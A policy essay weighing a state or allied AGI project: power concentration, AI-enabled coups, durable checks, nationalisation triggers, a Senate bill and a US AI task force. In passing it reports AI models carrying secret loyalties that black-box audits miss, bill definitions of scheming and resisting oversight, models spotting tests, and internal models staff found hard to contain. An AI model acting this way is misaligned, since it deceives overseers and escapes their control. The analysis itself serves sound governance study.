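That depends on which danger the project is supposed to reduce. If the main fear is that one government will use AGI to dominate the world, the founders' veto over the AI's goals and its release would be a real protection. MacAskill expects the allies to insist on such checks because they would fear one another. But his draft treaty doesn't mention the veto, the kill switches or the divided weights, so the United States could remove much of the protection if the draft stayed as it is.

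The plan offers less protection against the risk that people will lose control of AI by developing it too fast. The United States would largely set the pace, so a US government determined to beat China could hurry almost as much as it could in a national project. Belfield's partnership has the same weakness, since the allies could only complain or leave. Giving the allies a veto over each large increase in capability would help more, though the US government would probably resist it.

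The project also wouldn't represent most of the world, since its nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought's note calls this arrangement unjust to the rest, but also says the United States is unlikely to accept a smaller role. The shared project might still be fairer than an American one in which nobody else had a vote or a share of the profits. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote about it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself fairly modestly, and that companies will learn to make AI safe because their customers want it.

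## Could the project's power be kept in check?

A project that replaced competing developers would give the people who ran it AI that nobody else had. The most serious objection is that they could use it to escape the control of voters, courts and other countries. Laws could forbid this, but somebody would have to enforce them against what might be the most capable organisation in the world.

### How a project would concentrate power

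In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson describe several ways ending competition would concentrate power. The project would have no competitors to expose its misconduct, and outsiders would lose tools for investigating it. The researchers who broke into OpenAI in September, for example, used a model from its rival Anthropic. If one project had the only frontier models, investigators would have to use weaker models or ask the project for access to its own.

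The public would probably get less access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell better models sooner, to more people and at lower prices, whereas a monopoly could keep its best models for itself. Hadshar and Davidson have in mind future abilities that matter far more than those of today's chatbots. A newspaper or an opposition party with only old models would find it hard to check what a government with the newest ones was doing.

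A single project would also work more closely with the executive, because the president can pay much more attention to one project than to each of five. The project would be able to use the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. In June 2026 the government quickly restricted Anthropic's models, but it might hesitate to do the same to a project whose success it had promised.

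In the worst case, a small group could seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that people who want to take over a country have always needed many soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and any of them may refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this obstacle. The danger is greatest if the AI obeys the head of an institution regardless of the law, if it has hidden loyalties, or if only a few people can use its most powerful abilities.

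Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it (both figures are invented). The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI replaces 90 of those people, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%. Real conspirators influence one another, and frightened staff may all keep quiet, so needing many people offers less protection than the first figure suggests. But that protection would still shrink as AI took over the work.

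Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would probably make it easier to give a model a secret loyalty to one person or group without being detected. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) finds that auditors who can't look inside a model may miss such a loyalty. If the armed forces, the tax office and the police all used models from the same project, one hidden loyalty could affect all of them.

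The good intentions of the people running the project would offer limited protection against abuse of its power. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a single successful project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who want to use it for good. Cotton-Barratt suspects that power corrupts mainly by insulating people from the pressures that make them treat others decently, though this is his current view, not a research finding. Great power would also attract people who wanted it for its own sake. Even if the project never did anything wrong, everyone else would be at its mercy, much as a slave is at the mercy of a kind master.

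The essay is deliberately one-sided. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project may be inevitable or even the best option available, and says he would have more trust in a decision to create one if the decision-makers fully recognised the project's flaws.

### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a more extreme danger. It assumes that developers can make AI follow a chosen set of principles. The project's governing board would be the obvious candidate to choose those principles and settle cases they don't cover. If AGI then turned itself into superintelligence very quickly, the board would control something that might be able to run almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. Nobody could force the board to give power back, though it could choose to, for example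 by handing the weights to elected leaders.

Whether the project's power could be kept in check depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can achieve without outside suppliers. If progress needed new chip factories that took years to build, other countries would have time to respond.

A private company is the least likely developer to become a world government. Its own government has far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over. Nobody inside the country has these advantages over a state project. But Forethought argues that taking the risk of a company becoming a world government seriously makes a government-led project more desirable, because corporate governance wasn't designed to control political power. A chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even a faithful board would answer to a small number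 of shareholders. Private development may therefore make a takeover less likely, but a takeover by a company would be worse than one by a state project.

In response to this tension, the note argues that a government would probably step in anyway, and then create a state project in haste and without allies. This is a good reason to prepare a project in advance but a weaker reason to start one, since events in June showed that a government can intervene forcefully without taking over a company.

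Forethought would prefer several democracies to share control, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It argues that going from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. But this comparison works only if what matters is the ratio rather than the number of people added. The second step would add billions of people who would otherwise have no say in their own government. A stronger argument for a coalition is the practical one that the United States would probably refuse to join a global democracy.

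### Do companies already have too much power?

Supporters of public control can reply that AI is already in the hands of a few people whom nobody elected. Konwinski (2026) objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who may work at the frontier, and justify this on safety grounds. Sanders adds in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the companies built their models from the writing, art and code of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Sam Altman has said that it might be better if building AGI were "a government project".

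A company could become dangerous without staging a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar discusses a future in which elections continue and AI makes most people richer, so voters have little reason to complain. In this future, a few oligarchs work behind the scenes to decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

Competition might not prevent this. It constrains a company only on things that customers care about and can check, and they can't easily check whether a model has a secret loyalty. If automated AI research put one company far ahead, it would also no longer need to fear its rivals. Cotton-Barratt thinks several developers would be much less worrying than one, but warns that they could collude, and that even with three, very few people would hold a great deal of power.

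Under private ownership, the government is still independent of the company and can investigate and punish its owners. If the state owns the project, the officials who would investigate it might have to choose between enforcing the law and protecting their most valuable asset.

### Ackerman, Thierer and the argument over nationalisation

By the summer of 2026 this had become an ordinary political dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, had warned other company heads that supporters of nationalising AI had the momentum. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned against government stakes while Trump was considering them (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

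In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for a government takeover of the AI companies. He notes that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and still works on AI. Many people suspect that such predictions are advertising, and the public can't tell because it can't see inside the companies. If the predictions are sincere, a few private companies are risking everyone's lives. If they aren't, the companies are deceiving the public about a technology that could put many people out of work. Ackerman thinks the owners shouldn't be in charge in either case.

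In an earlier Forever Wars newsletter, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, Ackerman argued that if AI is as important to national security as company heads say, it is too important to belong to a few billionaires. Only the state, he wrote, has enough power to match theirs. Some readers took his October column for a call to rescue failing companies. Three days later, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing and that the issue was sovereignty.

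This is a strong case against leaving the owners unsupervised, but it doesn't show that officials would be more trustworthy. One of his examples is also unfair. He says a bill that Anthropic supports permits AI to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. By his own account, though, that number is the level of harm above which regulators should block a model's release, which doesn't make smaller disasters legal.

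Taking over the AI companies by his method would also weaken the courts just before somebody had to restrain the government. The newsletter relies on judges' reluctance to interfere in national security cases, and suggests that a government might have to get round the ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills by adding judges to the Supreme Court or threatening to do so.

Other supporters want a gentler transfer. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose rescuing the two companies only if investors abandon them. Congress would oversee the research as it does at national laboratories, while local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. The new agencies would aim to make AI useful rather than build AGI. This design is less dangerous than a race for superintelligence,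 and the bodies running the data centres would have some control over what the researchers could train.

Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His most important argument is that if people get much of their information from AI, whoever controls the AI can influence what they know and say. He describes how the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of a war and over jokes about the president. A person who distrusts one model can compare it with another if there are many independent ones, but a government monopoly would remove that protection.

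He also warns that a small stake can give the government a lot of control. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Companies that depend on officials' goodwill may work harder to please them than to improve their products, and officials may begin to protect the companies they are meant to supervise. The economist Alfred Kahn helped Congress abolish the board that regulated American airlines because he found this problem so entrenched there.

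Thierer's examples support suspicion of state power, but the broadcasters in them were private companies. A government can pressure a company it doesn't own by threatening its licence, so private ownership protects speech only if the law also limits what officials may demand. Thierer also prefers general taxes and regulation to special controls on AI, but those general measures would do little to slow a race.

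Some people on the left reject nationalisation too. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is designed to make labour cheaper and concentrate power, and that a new owner wouldn't change this. It responds to Jacobin's earlier *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argued that a public bailout should mean public ownership.

Ackerman and Thierer both fear that a small group will control AI, but they trust different checks on that group. Ackerman trusts elections, because voters can dismiss a government but not a company's owners. Thierer trusts competition, which lets customers leave a company unless it is a monopoly. A powerful project could weaken both checks, because it might help the governing party stay in office and would have no competitors for customers to turn to.

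### Which checks would last?

Limits on a project might not last once it succeeds because, as Hadshar and Davidson put it, they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". Competition also depends on policy, since governments enforce antitrust law and can merge companies or cut off their customers, so the difference is one of degree. But to end competition, a government would have to overcome several rich companies, while a project might need only the consent of a few officials to end its own restrictions.

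| Check | How a project or its government could escape it | What outsiders would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Split control | Seize the keys, chips and buildings within reach | Whatever is out of reach |
| Outside auditors | Deny them access or dismiss them | Their earlier findings |
| Published rules for the AI | Change the rules, or secretly train a model without them | The old rules, for comparison |
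| Courts and legislatures | Disobey, or find money elsewhere | Legal authority, perhaps without force |
| Whistleblower protection | Punish staff anyway, or replace them with AI | Anything already disclosed |
| Compulsory sharing | Stop handing over new models | The weights already delivered |

A check on the project's power is hard to withdraw if outsiders already have something the project can't take back, or if the project needs their help to continue. A right to be told or consulted is easy to withdraw if it is all that outsiders have.

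**Compulsory sharing** can pass this test, depending on what the project shares. The project could cut off online access to a model in minutes, as Anthropic did in June, but it couldn't recall weights that other companies had already copied. Those companies could keep running the model, study it for secret loyalties and use it to build their own. Their advantage would fade as the model aged. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a six-month-old model would be as outdated as a five-year-old one is at the old pace. The companies would therefore also need enough chips and skilled staff to start training again, and a ban on outside training would tend to scatter both. Konwinski's proposed research commons, with the resources to compete, would keep some of this expertise independent of the project.

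**Split control** also gives outsiders solid protection, whether through founders' vetoes and kill switches or through separately owned data centres. Suppose an abuse needs the consent of six of nine governments, and each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least six agree is about 1 in 16,000, compared with 1 in 10 for a project under one government. Allies do not decide independently, especially when they rely on the same country for their defence, so the real protection would be much smaller. It would also weaken once the project's AI could design replacements for the partners' chip equipment and the project's own factories could build them.

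**Courts and legislatures** would have most influence early on. A court can declare an action illegal, but it depends on the executive to enforce the decision. Congress could pass a law ending the project, but would need two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoed it. Congress would be in a much stronger position if the project's powers expired every two years, because either chamber could then end them by refusing to renew them, as with the Defense Production Act. Making the project pay its earnings into the Treasury would keep it dependent on budget votes. *AGI and World Government* similarly recommends a temporary mandate, partly because people will know more about how to govern AGI later. Someone would still have to enforce the expiry date, so it works best if the data centres need fresh approval from the project's overseers to keep running.

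**Outside auditors** are easier to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal departments. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not order the government to reinstate the inspectors. The special inspector general that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could be dismissed in the same way. Auditors appointed by several countries or branches of government would be harder to dismiss together. They would also need continuous access to the weights and training records, since an audit reveals little about a loyalty that somebody builds into a model afterwards.

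**Published rules for model behaviour** would make some abuses easier to recognise. The rules could forbid the AI to help anyone seize power illegally, including the president and the project's own managers. Anyone could then check whether the public models follow the rules. But the people best placed to attempt a coup would have access to internal models, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove the rule. The rule is more useful if no one can start a training run alone and independent staff must approve any change to the AI's principles before it takes effect.

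Whistleblower protection works only if enough people know what the project is doing. Replacing staff with AI would reduce that number even if the law stayed the same. A project could require people from separate organisations to take part in its most sensitive work, although this would slow the project down and give spies more people to recruit. Once a secret is public, nobody can withdraw it, but publicity helps only if courts, voters or other countries can still act on it.

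The most durable checks conflict with the usual reasons for creating a single project. Giving the model weights to several companies makes theft easier. Keeping independent teams ready to train frontier models makes it easier for the race to resume, and giving foreign governments real control over the chips makes it harder to react quickly. A project that rejected all three checks to avoid these problems would depend mostly on audits, published rules and court orders, which restrain the people in charge only while they are too weak to act without permission.

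## What evidence should trigger the decision, and who should judge it?

The checks on a project that are hardest to remove, such as foreign control of some of its chips, also take the longest to negotiate, and a frightened government is unlikely to wait for them. A government that wants the option of a project with such checks therefore has to decide in advance what evidence would make it consider one. In June 2026 the US government had no agreed test even for restricting a finished model, and had to improvise.

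Naming the trigger in advance makes it harder for people who already want a project to present almost any alarming event as the reason for one, and harder for opponents to keep asking for more evidence. Companies would also know what might end their independence, which gives them a reason to avoid it.

Companies can game a published trigger. A developer could keep a training run just below a limit, or stop using a test that its next model might fail. And no one can list every event that might matter. It is therefore safer for a trigger to reopen the decision and set a deadline for it than to create a project automatically.

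A good trigger has to be measurable, so that people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether it has happened. It also has to come early enough to leave time to prepare. Nevo's secure data centres would take two or three years to build, so a warning six months before the danger would come too late to build them.

The hardest requirement is that the trigger should justify a project and not just stricter regulation. Under the five-step test, a project is required only if well-regulated companies can't reduce the danger to a tolerable level. Evidence that AI has become more dangerous doesn't show that. Better evidence would be that a developer had kept training after a regulator lawfully ordered it to stop, or that spies had stolen model weights from a company that met the government's security standard. Such failures may come late, so a government would also need early warnings to know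 when to start preparing.

### Washington's four triggers

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could move Washington closer to taking control of AI companies. These are predictions about what would make a government act, so they bear more directly on whether a project is inevitable than on whether it is needed.

**A capability threshold** is the easiest trigger to measure. The essay's examples are models that can find unknown software flaws, make biological engineering much easier, or pursue long research goals by themselves. It treats Mythos as an early case. Testers can detect such abilities before release, though perhaps not before the company has started using the model internally. The right response depends on the ability. If a model is good at hacking, the response is to restrict access and repair vulnerable software, which is roughly what happened with Mythos. A model that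 can automate AI research is a better reason to consider a project, because the danger could grow inside the company before any release, but regulators might be able to limit how the company uses the model instead.

**Loss of visibility** means that regulators learn too late about a major training run, a jump in capability or a release, or can't evaluate it independently. Because this evidence appears only after the warning has failed, an earlier measure would be the share of advanced chips whose use auditors can account for. That share would have to be very high. On Epoch AI's figures, a run of 10^26 operations needs at most 0.5% of the world's chips, so the chips would be sufficient for ten such runs if auditors could not account for 5%. The obvious response is better reporting and inspection, because a project would let its government see the project's own work but would not reveal a secret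 run elsewhere.

**Military dependence** grows gradually. A government could measure it by asking which operations would stop if one supplier withdrew its model. The Cairo Review predicts that a state that depends on a model will demand guaranteed access and the right to override the company. So far, the US government has responded by looking for more suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, a presidential memo of June 2026 gives agencies 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so they can quickly adopt models from several companies. The memo also tells agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, as Government Executive reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Both measures assume that private companies will keep building the models.

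**A geopolitical shock** could be a Chinese breakthrough, a loophole that gives China large amounts of computing power abroad, or evidence that China has integrated frontier models into its armed forces in a threatening way. This is the least reliable of the four triggers. Governments often have to judge a rival's progress from fragmentary evidence, as the Americans did with the German atomic bomb program. A shock also arrives late and creates pressure to hurry. It would support starting a project only if pooling the American companies would lengthen the American lead by more than China's response would shorten it. A loophole in access to chips calls for better export controls rather than a project.

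### Beijing's five triggers

The Cairo Review thinks Beijing would consider harsher measures under five conditions. The table judges them by the same standard.

| Condition | Can officials measure it in time? | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| A company becomes indispensable and resists the state | They can see the refusal, but perhaps only once they depend on the company | Licence conditions or a second supplier |
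| A major safety or political incident | Only afterwards, and "political" can mean almost anything | Stricter rules or a halt |
| War, a crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten access to chips or models | They can see it, but too late to build much | Priority access to existing chips and models |
| US or allied developers cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on companies with different aims | Only with good intelligence about those developers | Possibly a project, or an agreement with the United States |
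| Companies rely on foreign data centres or investors in ways that weaken state control | Yes, from ownership and chip records | Limits on foreign computing and ownership |

A political incident is the worst of these grounds for deciding whether a project is needed, because it could include the spread of information the government dislikes. A project created for that reason would protect the government more than the public.

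The American breakthrough comes closest to justifying a project, but it has a dangerous counterpart on Washington's list. If each government treats the other's progress as a reason to take over its own companies, one false report could start both projects. Triggers based on a country's own developers, such as a failed inspection or a stolen model, are less likely to start projects in both countries. A government could also tell its rival in advance what its triggers are, though the rival would have to believe the list was complete.

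### The Senate bill that mentions nationalisation

On 29 September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would make the Energy Department test advanced AI and advise Congress on permanent oversight. The department would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Congress could consider nationalisation, but the bill would not give anyone the power to carry it out.

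Once the bill became law, the department would have 90 days to set up the testing programme and 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan, which it would then update at least once a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill includes no money for the programme.

Under the bill, developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release an advanced model without complying. The minimum fine would be $1 million per day. Over a year that comes to $365 million, about the top of Epoch AI's cost range for one training run of 10^26 operations. A judge could impose more, since the bill sets no maximum.

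The definitions matter most if Congress wants to use the test results as triggers.

| Term | Definition in the bill | Problem for a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI system | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer |
| Loss-of-control scenario | An AI breaks its instructions or rules, changes its safety limits, pursues unintended goals, or resists oversight, among other things | A trivial mistake could count |
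| Scheming behaviour | An AI deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do | Test results may depend on whether the model recognises the test |
| Artificial superintelligence | An AI works by itself for long periods towards broad goals, at least matches people at most tasks, and may be able to alter itself in ways that escape control | It is closer to AGI than to the usual meaning |

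The energy secretary could propose a different definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This requirement protects companies from sudden rule changes, but it could also leave a threshold out of date for years.

The main weakness of the bill's trigger is the phrase "seems likely to arise". The bill gives no probability or time period and names no one to make the judgement. One energy secretary could treat a 10% chance within a decade as enough, while another could wait for near certainty. Congress could improve the trigger by specifying a set of tests and a probability threshold, and by naming a person who must report when the evidence reaches that threshold.

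It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. A developer would have to cooperate from the time it took steps towards a large training run, which is early enough to be useful. But the bill's definition of a developer covers only models made "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a company might argue that this excludes a model it uses only for its own research.

Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), presented the bill as a way to track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cosponsored the bill on 19 March 2026, according to the policy tracker PRIA. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that Blackburn, who chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee, might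 have enough influence to get the committee to consider the bill, but that opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. The only action listed in Legisletter's *S. 2938* is the bill's referral to that committee on the day the senators introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

A later draft bill by Blackburn repeats the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" from S. 2938. The Cairo Review regards this as an early sign of contingency planning, not a plan to take over companies soon. The same seems true of S. 2938, which doesn't explain how the government would take over a company or pay its owners.

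### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force that could consider the same questions sooner. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, would lead it. Its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) also lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

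The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine what the federal government is responsible for. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, or 12 February if it began with the first meeting. The mandate is broad enough for the group to recommend a project but does not direct it to. Clayton said the president wanted the United States to remain the leader in superintelligence and to put Americans' interests first, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). He also wants to prevent overregulation that would stifle innovation, as AFP reported in *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

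At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and set up procedures, committees and a study of risks (Reuters, *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026). According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Four days after the meeting, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the group as focusing on how existing law could make the companies behave responsibly.

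On 3 December the task force's leaders and the heads of AI companies agreed on deadlines for four main goals of the voluntary accord the companies had signed with the White House. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) says one goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The auditors could provide some of the evidence for deciding whether a dedicated project is needed, especially if they can examine models the companies use only internally. Their value will depend on who chooses them, whether they can publish bad results, and what happens if a company ignores them. The accord isn't binding, so a company could miss the deadline without breaking the law.

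These measures are meant to make private development safer, but they could also help a government decide later whether to start a project, because it would be clear if the companies missed the accord's deadlines. If the companies gave auditors full access and fixed the problems the auditors found, the case for a project would be weaker. If they refused, Congress would have a reason to make these duties compulsory. A project would become a serious option only if compulsory rules failed too.

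### How much AI research does AI now do?

AI companies' own figures on automated AI research are the most closely watched evidence of approaching danger. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

This measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. Suppose Claude did its 26% instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest. The work would take 74% of the original time, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). On the same assumption, AI would have to do 90% of the work to make research ten times as fast, the speed in the AIR-10 milestone. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the work they lead, or smaller, if everyone has to wait for the same chips. Anthropic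 also used ratings from its own models to make the estimate, so a consistent error in those ratings would affect it.

The share's growth rate is more worrying than its current level. If the share kept growing by about four percentage points a month, it would pass 50% in February 2027, and a government that chose 50% as its trigger would then have almost no time to prepare. Growth may slow, since the easiest work probably came first, but a trigger based on the growth rate would give more warning than one based on the level alone.

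OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The 46% figure covers only tasks that people chose to hand over, and they may have chosen tasks they expected the agents to manage, so it doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research AI does. Long projects are also harder than short tasks. If a project consisted of five such tasks and the agents had an independent 46% chance of completing each, they would finish the whole project without help about 2% of the time. But agents can try again and people can correct them, so they can be useful long before they can work alone.

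Neither figure shows how safe the models are or whether a regulator could control them. Faster research leaves regulators less time and could let one company pull far ahead, so both figures support building a strong regulator soon. Justifying a project would also require showing that the regulator couldn't act in time and that a project could. A project would use the same automated researchers and might have just as much trouble supervising them.

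### What the fears of company staff show

The third recent piece of evidence is a 24 November Axios report, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more capable than their public ones, and staff have found the internal models hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees think the problem can be solved, while others want training to stop. They are also debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies.

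These employees have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, so their fears deserve attention. But the article reports opinions, and worried employees may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a journalist. Before these fears could trigger the decision, an independent team would have to repeat the tests, record how often models escaped their controls, and check whether they still escaped when the controls were better.

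The report suggests two problems. If nobody knows how to control these models, moving them to a government laboratory would not help, and a halt might be the right response. If the companies know what to do but would lose ground by waiting while rivals continue, a common limit on all developers might be enough. A project would have an advantage if that limit could not be enforced. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Regulators could check whether the companies do slow down, and whether either does so only when its rival does.

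A government could require several kinds of evidence before it reconsidered whether to start a project. Suppose it watches four signs, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in any year. The chance of at least one false alarm is 34%, but the chance of two or more is about 5%. Real signs are less independent, because one new model could set off several of them. Waiting for a second sign would also delay the response, so the first should be enough to start an investigation.

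### Who should judge?

**Government agencies** can combine test results with secret intelligence, but several have a stake in the answer. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would judge whether superintelligence was near, and its own laboratories would be obvious sites for a project. The National Security Agency helps run the testing that Trump's June executive order set up, and it uses Mythos for its own work. The Brennan Center reports that the NSA shares responsibility for the testing process with the Treasury and CISA, which has lost a third of its staff.

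Disputes inside the government make agencies less reliable judges. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described tension between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, wrote that the task force would have to reconcile bitterly divided factions in the Cabinet. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the order puts the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, while agencies with more cyber expertise only advise the department. The order also gives Wiles a role in designating the models it covers, so politics could affect which models get tested.

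Some officials prefer a civilian body to do the testing. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, supporters argue that only this approach can give the government an early look at new models while keeping the industry's trust. A civilian body would still need help from the intelligence agencies to judge foreign threats, but it would have less interest in using the models it tested.

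**Companies** know the most about their models, but they have reasons to exaggerate when they want investors or a rule that burdens competitors, and to play down danger when they want to release a product. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that large technology companies "cannot self-regulate" (quoted by Hardin, 2026, in *White House working group on AI*). Companies should have to supply the data and face penalties for hiding it, but they shouldn't decide whether it meets the trigger.

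**Legislatures** have the best claim to decide what a country should do, since voters can replace their members and a large project needs funding they approve. They are worse at judging technical evidence, and they are often slow. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but did not expect them to move quickly. Members may also favour a project that brings data centres and jobs to their districts, as NASA's projects brought jobs.

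**Independent panels** could judge the evidence without running a project or selling a model. But most people with the skills to serve on one have worked for an AI company or might want to, and whoever appoints a panel can influence its judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* mentions a related proposal for a self-regulatory organisation that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Self-regulatory organisations usually depend on their industry for money and staff, so this one might be well informed but slow to say that its members had failed.

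It would probably be best for one body to judge the evidence and another to decide what to do. A panel appointed by several institutions would judge whether the evidence met the trigger, and publish its reasons and any dissent. Its members would have secure terms and access to unreleased models, and could not work for a resulting project for several years. Agencies could give the panel secret evidence but could not overrule it. The legislature would then have to vote by a fixed date on what to do. If a company refused the panel access, the law could allow the company's next training run to be stopped until the panel had seen enough.

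### Acting too early or too late

A project created too early would end useful competition, concentrate power and perhaps provoke China, even though regulation might have handled the danger. It might also be hard to undo. The James Madison Institute, which opposes giving security agencies first access to new models, warns that government chokepoints tend to expand and invite political capture. A project created too late might inherit models that nobody could control, and might lack secure buildings and agreed limits on its own power.

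How much evidence to require depends on how bad these mistakes are. Let *E* be the harm from creating an unnecessary project, *L* the harm from failing to create a necessary one in time, and *p* the probability that it is necessary. Creating the project has the lower expected harm when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*E*, that is, when *p* is above *E*/(*E* + *L*). This threshold is 20% if being late is four times as bad as creating an unnecessary project, and 50% if the two are equally bad. People who mainly fear losing control of AI will therefore accept weaker evidence than people who mainly fear a government monopoly, even when they agree on the probability.

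Preparation needs much less evidence because most of it is cheap and reversible. Suppose *E* is 1 and *L* is 4, and that vetting staff, building secure data centres and drafting a law would cost 0.1 and halve the harm of being late. Preparation would then prevent an average harm of 2*p*, which exceeds its cost when *p* is above 5%. The political risk is that officials who have spent years preparing a project may look for reasons to launch it. The law could reduce that risk by also naming the evidence that would require ending the preparations, or closing the project if it had begun.
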